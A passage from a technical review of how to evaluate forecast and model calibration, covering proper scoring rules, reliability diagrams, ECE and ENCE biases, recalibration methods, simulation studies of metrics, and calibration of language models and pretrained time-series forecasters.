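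Comparing sharpness is a good way to catch very wasteful forecasts, but it can mislead in closer cases. C and the recalibrated A both have correct pooled coverage and an average predictive variance of 5. The recalibrated A's 90% intervals are wider than C's on average, at plus or minus 3.85 degrees compared with 3.29, but her 50% intervals are narrower, at plus or minus 1.08 degrees compared with 1.35. A user who compared only 50% intervals would therefore prefer A, even though she can't tell calm days from rough ones.

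Gneiting and colleagues also showed that pooled coverage is too weak a condition for their principle. In their simulation of 10,000 occasions, three forecasters with flawed distributions had PIT histograms as flat as the ideal forecaster's. One of them, based on an example by Hamill, issues the forecast of one of three students, chosen at random each time. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's half a unit too low, and the third states a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, but the pooled coverage is never off by more than about a third of a percentage point. Gneiting and colleagues add that a forecaster with correct pooled coverage can still be sharper than the ideal one, so picking the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram can be a mistake.

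### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule gives a more dependable comparison. It penalizes each forecast according to the outcome, and a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating what she believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast would give her a higher expected penalty.

For a yes-or-no event, the best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, coded as 1 or 0. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

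$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-y)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if $p = q$. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

The counterpart for numerical forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976. It applies the Brier score to the event that the outcome is at most $x$, and adds up the results over every threshold $x$:

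$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2 dx .$$

The result is in the units of the outcome, and lower is better. The table compares the four forecasters, with A and D both before and after recalibration.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average predictive variance | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 89% | 5 | 1.21 |
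| A, recalibrated | 50% | 90% | 5 | 1.19 |
| B | 26% | 59% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| C | 50% | 90% | 5 | 1.13 |
| D | 53% | 80% | 5 | 1.26 |
| D, recalibrated | 50% | 90% | 13.9 | 1.26 |

C necessarily has the best score because she states the correct distribution every day. Recalibration gives D perfect pooled coverage but hardly improves his score, because his intervals still vary at random.

But a good score doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, because proper scores measure overall quality and not calibration alone (Prati and Johari, 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*). *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless ranks 15 language models' calibration by Brier score. Its most accurate model was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. A model with the same accuracy that stated 82.7% confidence for every answer would be perfectly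 calibrated but would have a worse score, 0.143.

### Stronger forms of calibration

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, arrange different definitions of calibration in a hierarchy. The strongest is auto-calibration. It requires that whenever a model issues a particular distribution $F$, the outcomes really do follow it:

$$P(Y\le y \mid F) = F(y)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

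Auto-calibration implies several weaker properties that each concern one feature of the forecast. Under threshold calibration, for example, among all the days on which a model gave a 30% chance of at most 25 degrees, the temperature is at most 25 degrees on 30% of them. Under quantile calibration, among all the days on which the model's 90% quantile was 25 degrees, the 90% quantile of the actual temperatures is also 25 degrees. Correct pooled coverage is among the weakest calibration properties and implies none of these conditional ones.

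For a yes-or-no outcome, the stated probability fully determines the predictive distribution, so grouping cases by that probability tests auto-calibration directly. A classifier's reliability diagram is therefore a stricter test than the coverage curve for numerical forecasts, even though both are called reliability diagrams and are compared with the same diagonal.

The recalibrated D fails auto-calibration. His 90% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes when he issues his narrower distribution, and almost all outcomes when he issues the wider one. Levi's random forecaster fails in the same way. The recalibrated A passes because her stated uncertainty never varies, which is also why A passed on the error-versus-uncertainty plot. But her CRPS is still worse than C's.

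Gneiting and Resin note that even a perfect forecast, which is auto-calibrated, fails a test that compares the stated standard deviation with the spread of the outcomes. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster always states a standard deviation of 1, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.41 because the mean changes from day to day. The definition by Levi and colleagues avoids this problem by using the errors around the forecast instead of the spread of the outcomes.

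Levi and colleagues are right that we can learn little from pooled coverage alone about whether uncertainties are informative. But their criticism is weaker against an evaluation that also reports proper scores or coverage within groups.

### Bins, sparse data and missing counts

A classifier's reliability diagram can change a lot with the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look drastically different, and the one with 10 bins has a sharp spike at a stated probability of about 25%. The data cover one rainy season, with fewer than 100 forecasts, so a few rainy days could move a point a long way.

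If a bin has 20 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, the share of right answers differs from 80% by 7 percentage points on average through chance alone, even if the model's confidence is correct. With 200 answers, the average difference is about 2 points.

These chance differences inflate ECE, just as they inflate ENCE. A perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.07. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the upward bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the bias can also differ between models. One reason is that chance differences are smaller near 0% and 100% than near 50%, so they inflate ECE less for a model that is nearly always very confident.

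One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *V-ECE* (2026) instead proposes learning the pattern of miscalibration from one part of the data and measuring it on another. A poorly learned pattern can only make the estimate too low, so noise in the fit no longer makes a perfectly calibrated model appear miscalibrated.

Guo and colleagues point out that their diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains. A bin with one case then looks as important as a bin with a thousand. A histogram of the stated probabilities below the diagram shows these counts and how sharp the forecasts are.

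Where a point is plotted within its bin also affects how large the gap between confidence and accuracy looks. Some authors plot it at the centre of the bin, but Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends using the average confidence of the cases in the bin. For example, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well the language model GPT-5.6-sol answered questions and judged its own answers. Nearly all its answers were in the 90–100% bin, with an average confidence of about 98% and an accuracy of about 82%. Plotting that bin at its centre, 95%, would shrink the apparent gap from about 16 percentage points to 13.

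### When equal confidence hides unlike cases

A bin can lie exactly on the diagonal even if the model's predicted probability is wrong for every case in it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.09 is unavoidable randomness and 0.16 comes from giving both groups the same prediction.

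Recalibration can't recover that 0.16. It replaces each stated probability with another, so cases that had the same probability before still have the same probability afterwards. To separate them, the model has to use more of the information in its inputs.

*ConfidenceBench* shows how pooling can hide differences between groups. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and wording questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Averaging over all the questions would understate its overconfidence on the spatial and wording questions.

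Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that shows such differences within each bin. It splits the cases in a bin into two groups by their input features, choosing the split that makes the groups' accuracies differ most, and plots both groups. The split should come from separate data, because searching for the largest difference will produce one by chance even with a perfect model.

### Bands, monotone fits and split scores

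Consistency bands show how far the points could stray from the diagonal by chance. Like the band around a simulated confidence curve, they come from repeated simulations that assume the model is right, and they usually cover the middle 90% of the simulated values at each stated probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues, who credit Bröcker and Smith with this idea, also describe confidence bands, which surround the observed curve and show where the true curve might be.

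Both bands usually assume independent cases, so they are too narrow if a wet week contributes seven similar outcomes. Even with independent cases, a perfectly calibrated model with ten bins has about a 40% chance of at least one point falling outside its 95% band, because each band applies to a single point. For numerical forecasts, *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses simultaneous bands around the cumulative distribution of the PIT values. This plot needs no bins, and if the PIT values are uniform, the whole curve stays inside a 95% band in 95% of samples.

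With a monotone fit, the analyst doesn't have to choose bins for the classifier's diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that events don't become less frequent as the stated probability rises. Their procedure sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with each one in its own group. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, the procedure merges the two, until no such pairs remain. The remaining groups serve as bins, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram.

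In one set of ECMWF ensemble rain forecasts for Niamey, the procedure put all stated probabilities between 17% and 38% in one group. It rained on only 12.5% of those days. Probabilities between 40% and 81% formed another group, with rain on 48% of days. The procedure would smooth away a real reversal, where it rained less often when the stated probability was higher, but Dimitriadis and colleagues say practitioners routinely dismiss such reversals as artefacts.

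The same fit can split a proper score into three parts. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the fitted frequencies replaced the stated probabilities. Discrimination is how much better those fitted frequencies score than a constant forecast of the average frequency. Uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast. Together they give

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

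The table gives the Brier scores that Dimitriadis and colleagues report for the Niamey forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Long-run climate record | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

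The raw ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast would have. But it was second best at telling wet days from dry ones, and without its miscalibration it would have scored 0.200, better than the climate record's score. The split suggests that recalibrating the ensemble is worthwhile, which the total score doesn't show. The 0.200 is somewhat optimistic, because the same outcomes were used to fit the frequencies and to score them. For the same reason, even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show a little miscalibration.

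### A language model's confidence in its own proofs

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's stated confidence on unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with differential equations. The model had to choose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling and state a probability for each. It then worked on all of them until September 1, with access to the research literature and computing tools.

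The researchers excluded eight problems that someone had solved before the model stated its probabilities, and five with faulty formulations. The model settled nine of the remaining 87 (10.3%), with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which would imply about 54 solutions rather than nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
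|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Every point on the reliability diagram is far below the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.513. Chance can't explain a gap of this size. The last point looks the worst but is the least informative, because it represents a single problem, and a calibrated model would fail such a problem one time in ten. The eight problems in the 80–89% group are stronger evidence, because the model would solve three or fewer of them less than 1% of the time if the stated probabilities were right and the problems independent.

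Letting the model choose its own problems doesn't excuse the result, because a calibrated model's 70% predictions should come true 70% of the time even if it discards all predictions below 50%. But the selection means the experiment provides no evidence about lower probabilities. The researchers also set no fixed limit on effort, so the success rate depends partly on how long they let the model work.

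Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often treated a plausible first step as a complete proof. They also conclude that its probabilities were useful for ranking problems, because a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. But splitting the Brier score of 0.351 by the groups in the table shows that discrimination improves the score by only about 0.01, while miscalibration accounts for about 0.27 and uncertainty for 0.09.

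The evidence for the ranking is also weak. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Even if its probabilities contained no information, the top 17 would include four or more of the nine solved problems about 7% of the time. Some of the solved problems were closely related (one method settled three and another settled two), so the nine successes provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

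## Experiments that test the tests

When a model's uncertainty gets a poor score on real data, the data can't show whether the model or the score is at fault. Several groups have therefore generated outcomes from distributions they chose, and checked whether the usual tests accept correct uncertainties and reject wrong ones.

### Random uncertainties that pass

Levi and colleagues tested the coverage diagram. They drew 50,000 inputs uniformly between 0.1 and 1. For each input $x$, they drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and standard deviation $x$, so the input was also the true uncertainty. They trained a four-layer network to predict the outcomes, but drew the stated standard deviations at random between 1 and 10, regardless of the input. These were about ten times too large on average and contained no information about which cases were hard.

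They then recalibrated the uncertainties on 6,000 separate cases with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, which relabels each quantile to match the share of outcomes observed below it. This is always possible, however bad the uncertainties are, because that share never falls as the nominal level rises. Afterwards the coverage diagram followed the diagonal almost perfectly, but the stated standard deviations were still unrelated to the true ones, and the error-versus-uncertainty plot was clearly off the diagonal.

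Levi and colleagues also tried their own recalibration method, which multiplies every standard deviation by the same number. It couldn't fix random uncertainties either, but their plot showed the failure. If the network predicts the mean correctly, the RMSE is 0.61 at every level of stated uncertainty. The best single factor shrinks the stated values to between 0.19 and 1.92, which leaves an ENCE of about 52%.

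A control network, trained to output the standard deviations, learned them almost perfectly. After coverage-based recalibration, its coverage diagram looked almost the same as the one for random numbers. Only the plot of error against uncertainty distinguished the network from the random numbers.

### One scaling factor on road scenes

The single factor $s$ minimises the negative log-likelihood, the loss that trains networks with a variance output. With $z_i$ for the z-score of case $i$, the part that depends on $s$ is

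$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\log s + \frac{z_i^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

which is lowest when $s^2$ equals the average squared z-score. If the squared z-scores average 1.44, every standard deviation should grow by a factor of 1.2. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign before the second term, presumably a misprint, since it would drive $s$ to zero.)

Levi and colleagues applied this to an object detector, which draws a box around each car or pedestrian in an image. They trained the detector on everyday photographs, froze it, and trained an added output for the standard deviations, so the predicted boxes stayed the same. They used about 6,000 images from KITTI, a collection of road scenes, for recalibration and about 1,500 others, containing 37,000 objects, for testing.

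| Box coordinate | ENCE before | ENCE after one scaling factor | ENCE after coverage-based recalibration | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.26 |

Before recalibration, the points on the error-versus-uncertainty plots rose steadily but were all above the diagonal. The detector assigned higher uncertainty to harder boxes but was overconfident about all of them. The scaling factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. For vertical position, errors were on average 25.4% larger than the predicted uncertainty, and a factor of 1.2 would reduce that gap to 4.5%, close to the reported 4.7%. Some miscalibration remained, since a perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of only about 1% with 15 bins and this many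 independent objects.

The coverage-based method did better on position and worse on size. It worked here because relabelling the quantiles of normal distributions reshapes them all in the same way, which multiplies every standard deviation by the same number. This is why neither method changed the coefficient of variation. When Levi and colleagues left the detector's uncertainty output untrained, coverage-based recalibration again produced a nearly perfect coverage diagram. Their criticism therefore applies to coverage as a test, and they acknowledge that the recalibration method derived from it gives good results.

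Levi and colleagues caution that other tasks may need more complex recalibration. One example is the logP model that Rasmussen and colleagues trained on the most data, where the line through the error-versus-uncertainty plot had a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of 0.23. The model's small uncertainties were too small and its large ones too large, so multiplying them all by one factor cannot correct them. Rasmussen and colleagues propose taking the slope and intercept from validation data and replacing each $\sigma$ with slope × $\sigma$ + intercept. In one of their models of ionization energies, every bin agreed with the diagonal within its 95% interval after this correction. The method works only if the original points lie close to a straight line.

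### Faults that cancel

A coverage test can also miss milder faults than random uncertainties. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated normal errors with known standard deviations, then made the errors 25% larger where the standard deviation was below 5 and 20% smaller where it was above 5. The area between the coverage curve and the diagonal was 0.07 for each half of the data but close to zero for both together, because overconfidence in one half offset underconfidence in the other. The error-versus-uncertainty plot showed both faults.

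Their simulation also shows why a negative log-likelihood is hard to interpret by itself. Two groups of cases with equally correct uncertainties scored 2.33 and 3.39, only because the second group's uncertainties were larger.

When intervals are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others, the errors in coverage can cancel, and the usual test can even favour the worse of two methods. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) compared dropout with a bootstrap ensemble, whose networks each train on a different resample of the data. It used 100 data sets generated from a known curve. The noise was smallest in the middle and grew towards both ends, but both methods assumed it was constant. The bootstrap's 90% intervals contained 86% of outcomes and dropout's contained 83%, so the bootstrap looks better on the usual test.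 Because the noise was known, the paper could also calculate coverage at each input over all 100 data sets. This coverage typically differed from 90% by about 10 percentage points for the bootstrap and 7 for dropout.

Another experiment had few training points in the middle of the range. Dropout's 80% intervals had average coverage of 83%, closer to 80% than the bootstrap's 87%. But dropout's estimated uncertainty about the underlying curve shrank where data were scarce instead of growing, as the bootstrap's did and as it should have.

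A single data set can't test this part of the uncertainty, even if the true curve is known. Suppose the true curve is a straight line through the origin and a perfect method gives a 95% interval for its slope. Depending on whether that interval contains the true slope, the band contains the true line at every input or at none (apart from the origin). The method therefore scores 100% or 0% on any one data set, and its score averages 95% only over many data sets.

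### Four measures on four known distributions

In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared four measures: AUSE (the area between the confidence curve and the oracle), Spearman's rank correlation, the negative log-likelihood, and a calibration error based on squared gaps between nominal and observed coverage. They created four data sets. The first had constant noise, and the second had noise that varied with the input. In the third, each outcome came from one of two curves at random, and in the fourth, the test data covered a gap in the training data. They scored a five-network ensemble and an energy-based model, which can predict distributions with several peaks, against the true distribution.

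The true distribution had a calibration error of at most 0.0003 on every data set. Its AUSE, which should ideally be zero, was between 0.23 and 0.59, as Pernot's objection to the oracle would lead one to expect. The data with two curves gave the most striking result:

| Forecast | AUSE | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 | −0.04 |
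| Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.0018 | −0.65 | 0.01 |
| True distribution | 0.518 | 0.0001 | −0.79 | 0.01 |

The ensemble predicted the midpoint between the curves, with a standard deviation large enough to reach both. Almost every error was about as large as the predicted standard deviation, so ranking the predictions by uncertainty also ranked them nearly perfectly by error size. But the predicted normal distribution peaked where outcomes almost never fell, and the calibration error and the log-likelihood both reflected this mismatch.

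Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against rank correlation because it was close to zero everywhere, even for the true distribution, but those correlations are doubtful. The ensemble's AUSE of 0.007 means that its ranking nearly matched the oracle's, so its rank correlation should be near 1, not −0.04. On the data with varying noise, the true distribution should have a correlation of about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.03. A calculation error seems the most likely explanation.

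They also varied the size of the test set from 8 cases to 65,536. All four measures stabilized beyond about 1,000 cases. The calibration error was the most stable, and they recommend it for that reason and because they find it the easiest to interpret. They also see some uses for AUSE and the log-likelihood.

### Thirteen measures and controlled distortions

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets. The measures included ENCE and two similar binned measures, coverage at one level and at several, four proper scores, and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which combines interval width with a penalty for low coverage. The remaining measures were RMSE and sharpness.

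They trained an ensemble on each data set and ranked the data sets by each measure. The proper scores largely agreed with one another and with RMSE, and the measures based on coverage levels or bins formed a second group. On the real data, the two groups ranked the data sets in partly opposite orders. Some disagreement is expected because proper scores also reward accuracy, so an easily predicted data set can score well even if the stated uncertainty is wrong by a constant factor.

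The disagreement between measures matters more when researchers judge whether recalibration worked. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the real data sets and counted only changes of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results could report almost any recalibration as a success.

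To find out which measures were right, they took the real outcomes and drew a prediction around each one from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. They then distorted these predictions in four ways:

- They reduced all standard deviations by 10%.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors that ran from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases.
- They reduced all predicted values by 10%.
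- They multiplied the predicted values by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

Wibbeke and colleagues repeated the last distortion 100 times. CWC, ENCE and one of the similar binned measures detected it most consistently. The negative log-likelihood was the only proper score that detected it reliably. Measures of coverage at several levels wrongly indicated an improvement on about half the data sets. They recommend ENCE, because CWC requires the user to choose a penalty and checks only one interval level, and they advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

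CWC is sensitive mainly because of that penalty. At the setting they used, narrowing correct 95% intervals by 10% lowers coverage to 92.2% and makes the score 4.5 times as large, while widening them by 10% raises the score by only 10%. The score also doubles as soon as coverage falls below 95%, which can easily happen by chance.

The 3% threshold put the other proper scores at a disadvantage. Shrinking a correct normal forecast's standard deviation by 10% raises its expected CRPS by only 0.26%. Comparing the original and narrowed forecasts case by case could detect this increase with roughly 1,000 cases, but under the threshold it counts as no change. The same shrinkage raises ENCE from a chance level of a few percent to about 11%, an increase that easily exceeds the threshold.

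Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been correct. After the 10% cut in predicted values, several proper scores reported an improvement. Because Wibbeke and colleagues drew predictions around outcomes, and not outcomes around predictions, the most extreme predictions tended to overshoot. If $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error before the cut, the mean squared error afterwards is

$$0.81\,\sigma^2 + 0.01\,\overline{y^2},$$

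where $\overline{y^2}$ is the average squared outcome. This is below $\sigma^2$ whenever the typical outcome, measured from zero, is less than about 4.4 times the typical error. On such data the "degraded" predictions were more accurate than the originals.

### Why the recommendations differ

The two comparisons tested different metrics. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues didn't test ENCE, and Wibbeke and colleagues left out rank correlation because the earlier study had judged it inferior. Any mistake in those correlations therefore affected the later study too.

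The two studies also looked for different faults. Wibbeke and colleagues kept every distribution normal and changed only its centre and width. In two cases, they did this so that errors in opposite directions could cancel. ENCE is well suited to detecting such faults, unlike coverage. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues included an ensemble whose distribution had the wrong shape, which coverage can detect. ENCE would miss this fault because the ensemble's mean and standard deviation were both about right. An analyst who needs intervals as well as standard deviations therefore has reason to use both measures.

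Using normal errors also avoided ENCE's known problem with extreme values. Pernot simulated 1,000 perfectly calibrated data sets of 5,000 cases for each of many combinations of heavy-tailed errors and uncertainties. When the tails were heavy enough, the RMSE was too low on average compared with the stated uncertainty, so correct uncertainties looked too large. The average squared z-score stayed close to 1 except in the most extreme cases. Pernot had earlier proposed an alternative to ENCE that measures how far the variance of the z-scores in each bin is from 1. On the molecular energies, a few very large errors distorted ENCE when there were few bins but had little effect on this alternative.

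### From possible failures to common ones

One counterexample proves that a test can accept useless uncertainties, but it doesn't show how often real models produce them. Nobody would deliberately use random numbers as uncertainties, and the KITTI detector's uncertainties were informative before recalibration.

Milder cancellation occurs in trained models. Rasmussen and colleagues' nine logP models were random forests, which average many decision trees. In seven of them, the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal was 0.01 or less, even though small uncertainties were too small and large ones too large. All nine used the same method to predict the same property, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is elsewhere.

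Sluijterman and colleagues suggest basing simulations on real data to make them more realistic. They fitted a random forest to house prices in Boston suburbs and treated its predictions as the true average prices. They used a second forest for the true variances, then generated new prices from the two. In most simulations, 80% intervals from both the bootstrap and dropout contained close to 80% of the prices, but for almost every suburb the intervals were too wide or too narrow. The inputs were real, but the simulated noise was normally distributed and the forests were shallow, so actual prices might produce more or fewer such failures.

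## Comparisons of forecasting models on held-out time series

Forecast horizon is an obvious way to group held-out cases from real time series. In several studies that did this, calibration that looked good across all horizons combined was often much worse at individual horizons.

### An early comparison graded by eye

Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro, who stated the three expectations in 2022, tested them on hourly records of air pollution in Beijing and air pressure at a German weather station. Their networks used the past 12 hours to predict up to 12 hours ahead. Some were plain networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, and others were recurrent networks, which process the hours in order and carry forward information from earlier ones. The researchers combined both types with six sources of uncertainty: a variance output, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and three methods that randomise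 the network's weights.

This gave 24 combinations of data, network and method. Besides computing five numerical scores, the researchers used plots to grade each combination on its behaviour at longer horizons and on whether its errors rose with its stated uncertainty. Four combinations received a "Good" grade for their behaviour at longer horizons, six a "Moderate" and 14 a "Bad". The table shows four of the models for air pollution.

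| Model | Mean squared error | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Horizon | Error against uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ensemble | 0.34 | 0.17 | 1.61 | Bad | Good |
| Recurrent, variance output | 0.46 | 0.28 | 8.04 | Bad | Good |
| Plain, ensemble | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.86 | Good | Moderate |
| Plain, variance output | 0.45 | 0.21 | 5.57 | Good | Bad |

The recurrent ensemble ranked first on all five numerical scores for air pollution but got a "Bad" rating for how its uncertainty grew with forecast horizon. On air pressure, the recurrent dropout network did well on both plots but ranked ninth out of 12 on calibration error.

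The horizon grade is weak evidence about whether a model's stated uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro plotted the five scores against the horizon. They expected two measures of error to rise, the share of variance explained to fall, and the calibration error and negative log-likelihood to stay roughly constant. They graded a model "Good" if it met three of these expectations, so a model could earn that grade because its errors grew, even if its standard deviations never changed. The plots don't show the standard deviations. "Bad" meant that the results were inconclusive, so the recurrent ensemble's "Bad" grade doesn't show that its uncertainty failed to grow.

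Grading by eye also led to inconsistencies. The text lists the plain dropout network among the models that met the expectations on air pollution, but its grade in the table is "Moderate".

The other grade has a similar weakness. It is based on plots of the mean absolute error of all predictions whose standard deviation exceeds a rising threshold. Few predictions remain at the highest thresholds, yet a model whose line fluctuated there could get no better than "Moderate".

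A more serious problem is that each of the 24 combinations scored worse on negative log-likelihood than it would have with a constant standard deviation equal to its own test RMSE. The study's negative log-likelihood averages $\log\sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, so a model with that constant would score $\log(\mathrm{MSE}) + 1$, where MSE is the mean squared error. For the recurrent ensemble that is −0.08, much better than its actual score of 1.61. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because the test RMSE isn't known in advance, but the gaps are large.

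One likely reason is that most of the networks were apparently trained only to minimise squared error, in which case the spread of their predictions leaves out the noise in the data. The networks with a variance output also did badly, perhaps because they overfitted the training data. The study provides good evidence that these small networks' uncertainty estimates were poor, but little evidence about whether those estimates grew with the horizon.

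Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro called for methods designed for sequences. In *Beyond Static Uncertainty*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose one that carries a record of recent volatility into the forecast, so the standard deviation at each step depends on the steps before it. They report better calibration than competing models on nine benchmarks.

### Five pretrained models, scored over all horizons

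More recent comparisons test pretrained general-purpose models, which users can apply to new data without further training. Adler and colleagues tested five of them on six data sets, forecasting 64 steps ahead. For comparison, they also trained a classical statistical model (ARIMA) and a neural network (N-BEATS) on each data set.

Their calibration error is the average absolute gap between the nominal and observed share of outcomes below each of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The table gives the results in percentage points.

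| Data | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Glucose levels, every five minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Crime reports, daily | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patent filings, monthly | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

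Adler and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models are generally well calibrated, and treat a calibration error below 5 points as good. This standard is fairly loose. If forecast errors are normally distributed and a model's predicted standard deviations are 25% too small, its calibration error is only about 4.5 points, but its 80% intervals contain 66% of outcomes.

The pretrained models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, except on patents, where all were overconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest that the models generally lacked a consistent bias because their training directly penalises wrong quantiles. They also replaced the models' output layers and trained the replacements on the same data. Layers that output quantiles, a heavy-tailed distribution or a mixture of distributions had similar calibration errors, but those that output a normal distribution were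 consistently underconfident.

The comparison with ARIMA is less convincing. As a control, Adler and colleagues generated a series of independent normal values, for which ARIMA should be almost perfect. Its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, both on this series and on a simulated autoregression, which ARIMA should also handle well. This suggests a mistake in how the study calculated ARIMA's intervals, which would also have inflated ARIMA's errors on the real data. The pretrained models' scores don't depend on ARIMA, so they are unaffected.

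### Scoring each horizon separately

Averaging calibration over all horizons can hide large errors. Suppose a model forecasts two steps ahead, and 98% of outcomes fall below its 90% quantile at step one but only 82% at step two. Over both steps together, 90% of outcomes fall below the quantile, so the pooled error is zero even though the model is off by 8 percentage points at each step.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a later study, separates these effects. Let $p_h(\tau)$ be the share of outcomes at horizon $h$ that fall at or below the predicted $\tau$-quantile. With $H$ horizons and $Q$ quantile levels, the pooled and horizon-wise errors are

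$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\tau}\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} p_h(\tau)-\tau\right|, \qquad E_{\text{horizon}} = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h}\left|p_h(\tau)-\tau\right| .$$

The pooled error averages over horizons before taking absolute values, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The horizon-wise error takes absolute values before averaging. The quantile-conditioned error also separates forecasts within each horizon by the value of the predicted quantile. It detects, for example, a model whose quantiles are too high on busy days and too low on quiet ones. Each measure is at least as large as the one before, because each removes a way for errors to cancel.

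The study applied these measures to 14 pretrained models on 55 data set configurations, including energy, traffic, weather, finance and sales data. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for six of the models.

| Model | Pooled | Horizon-wise | Quantile-conditioned | Worst horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 14.9 |
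| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 19.4 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 24.1 |

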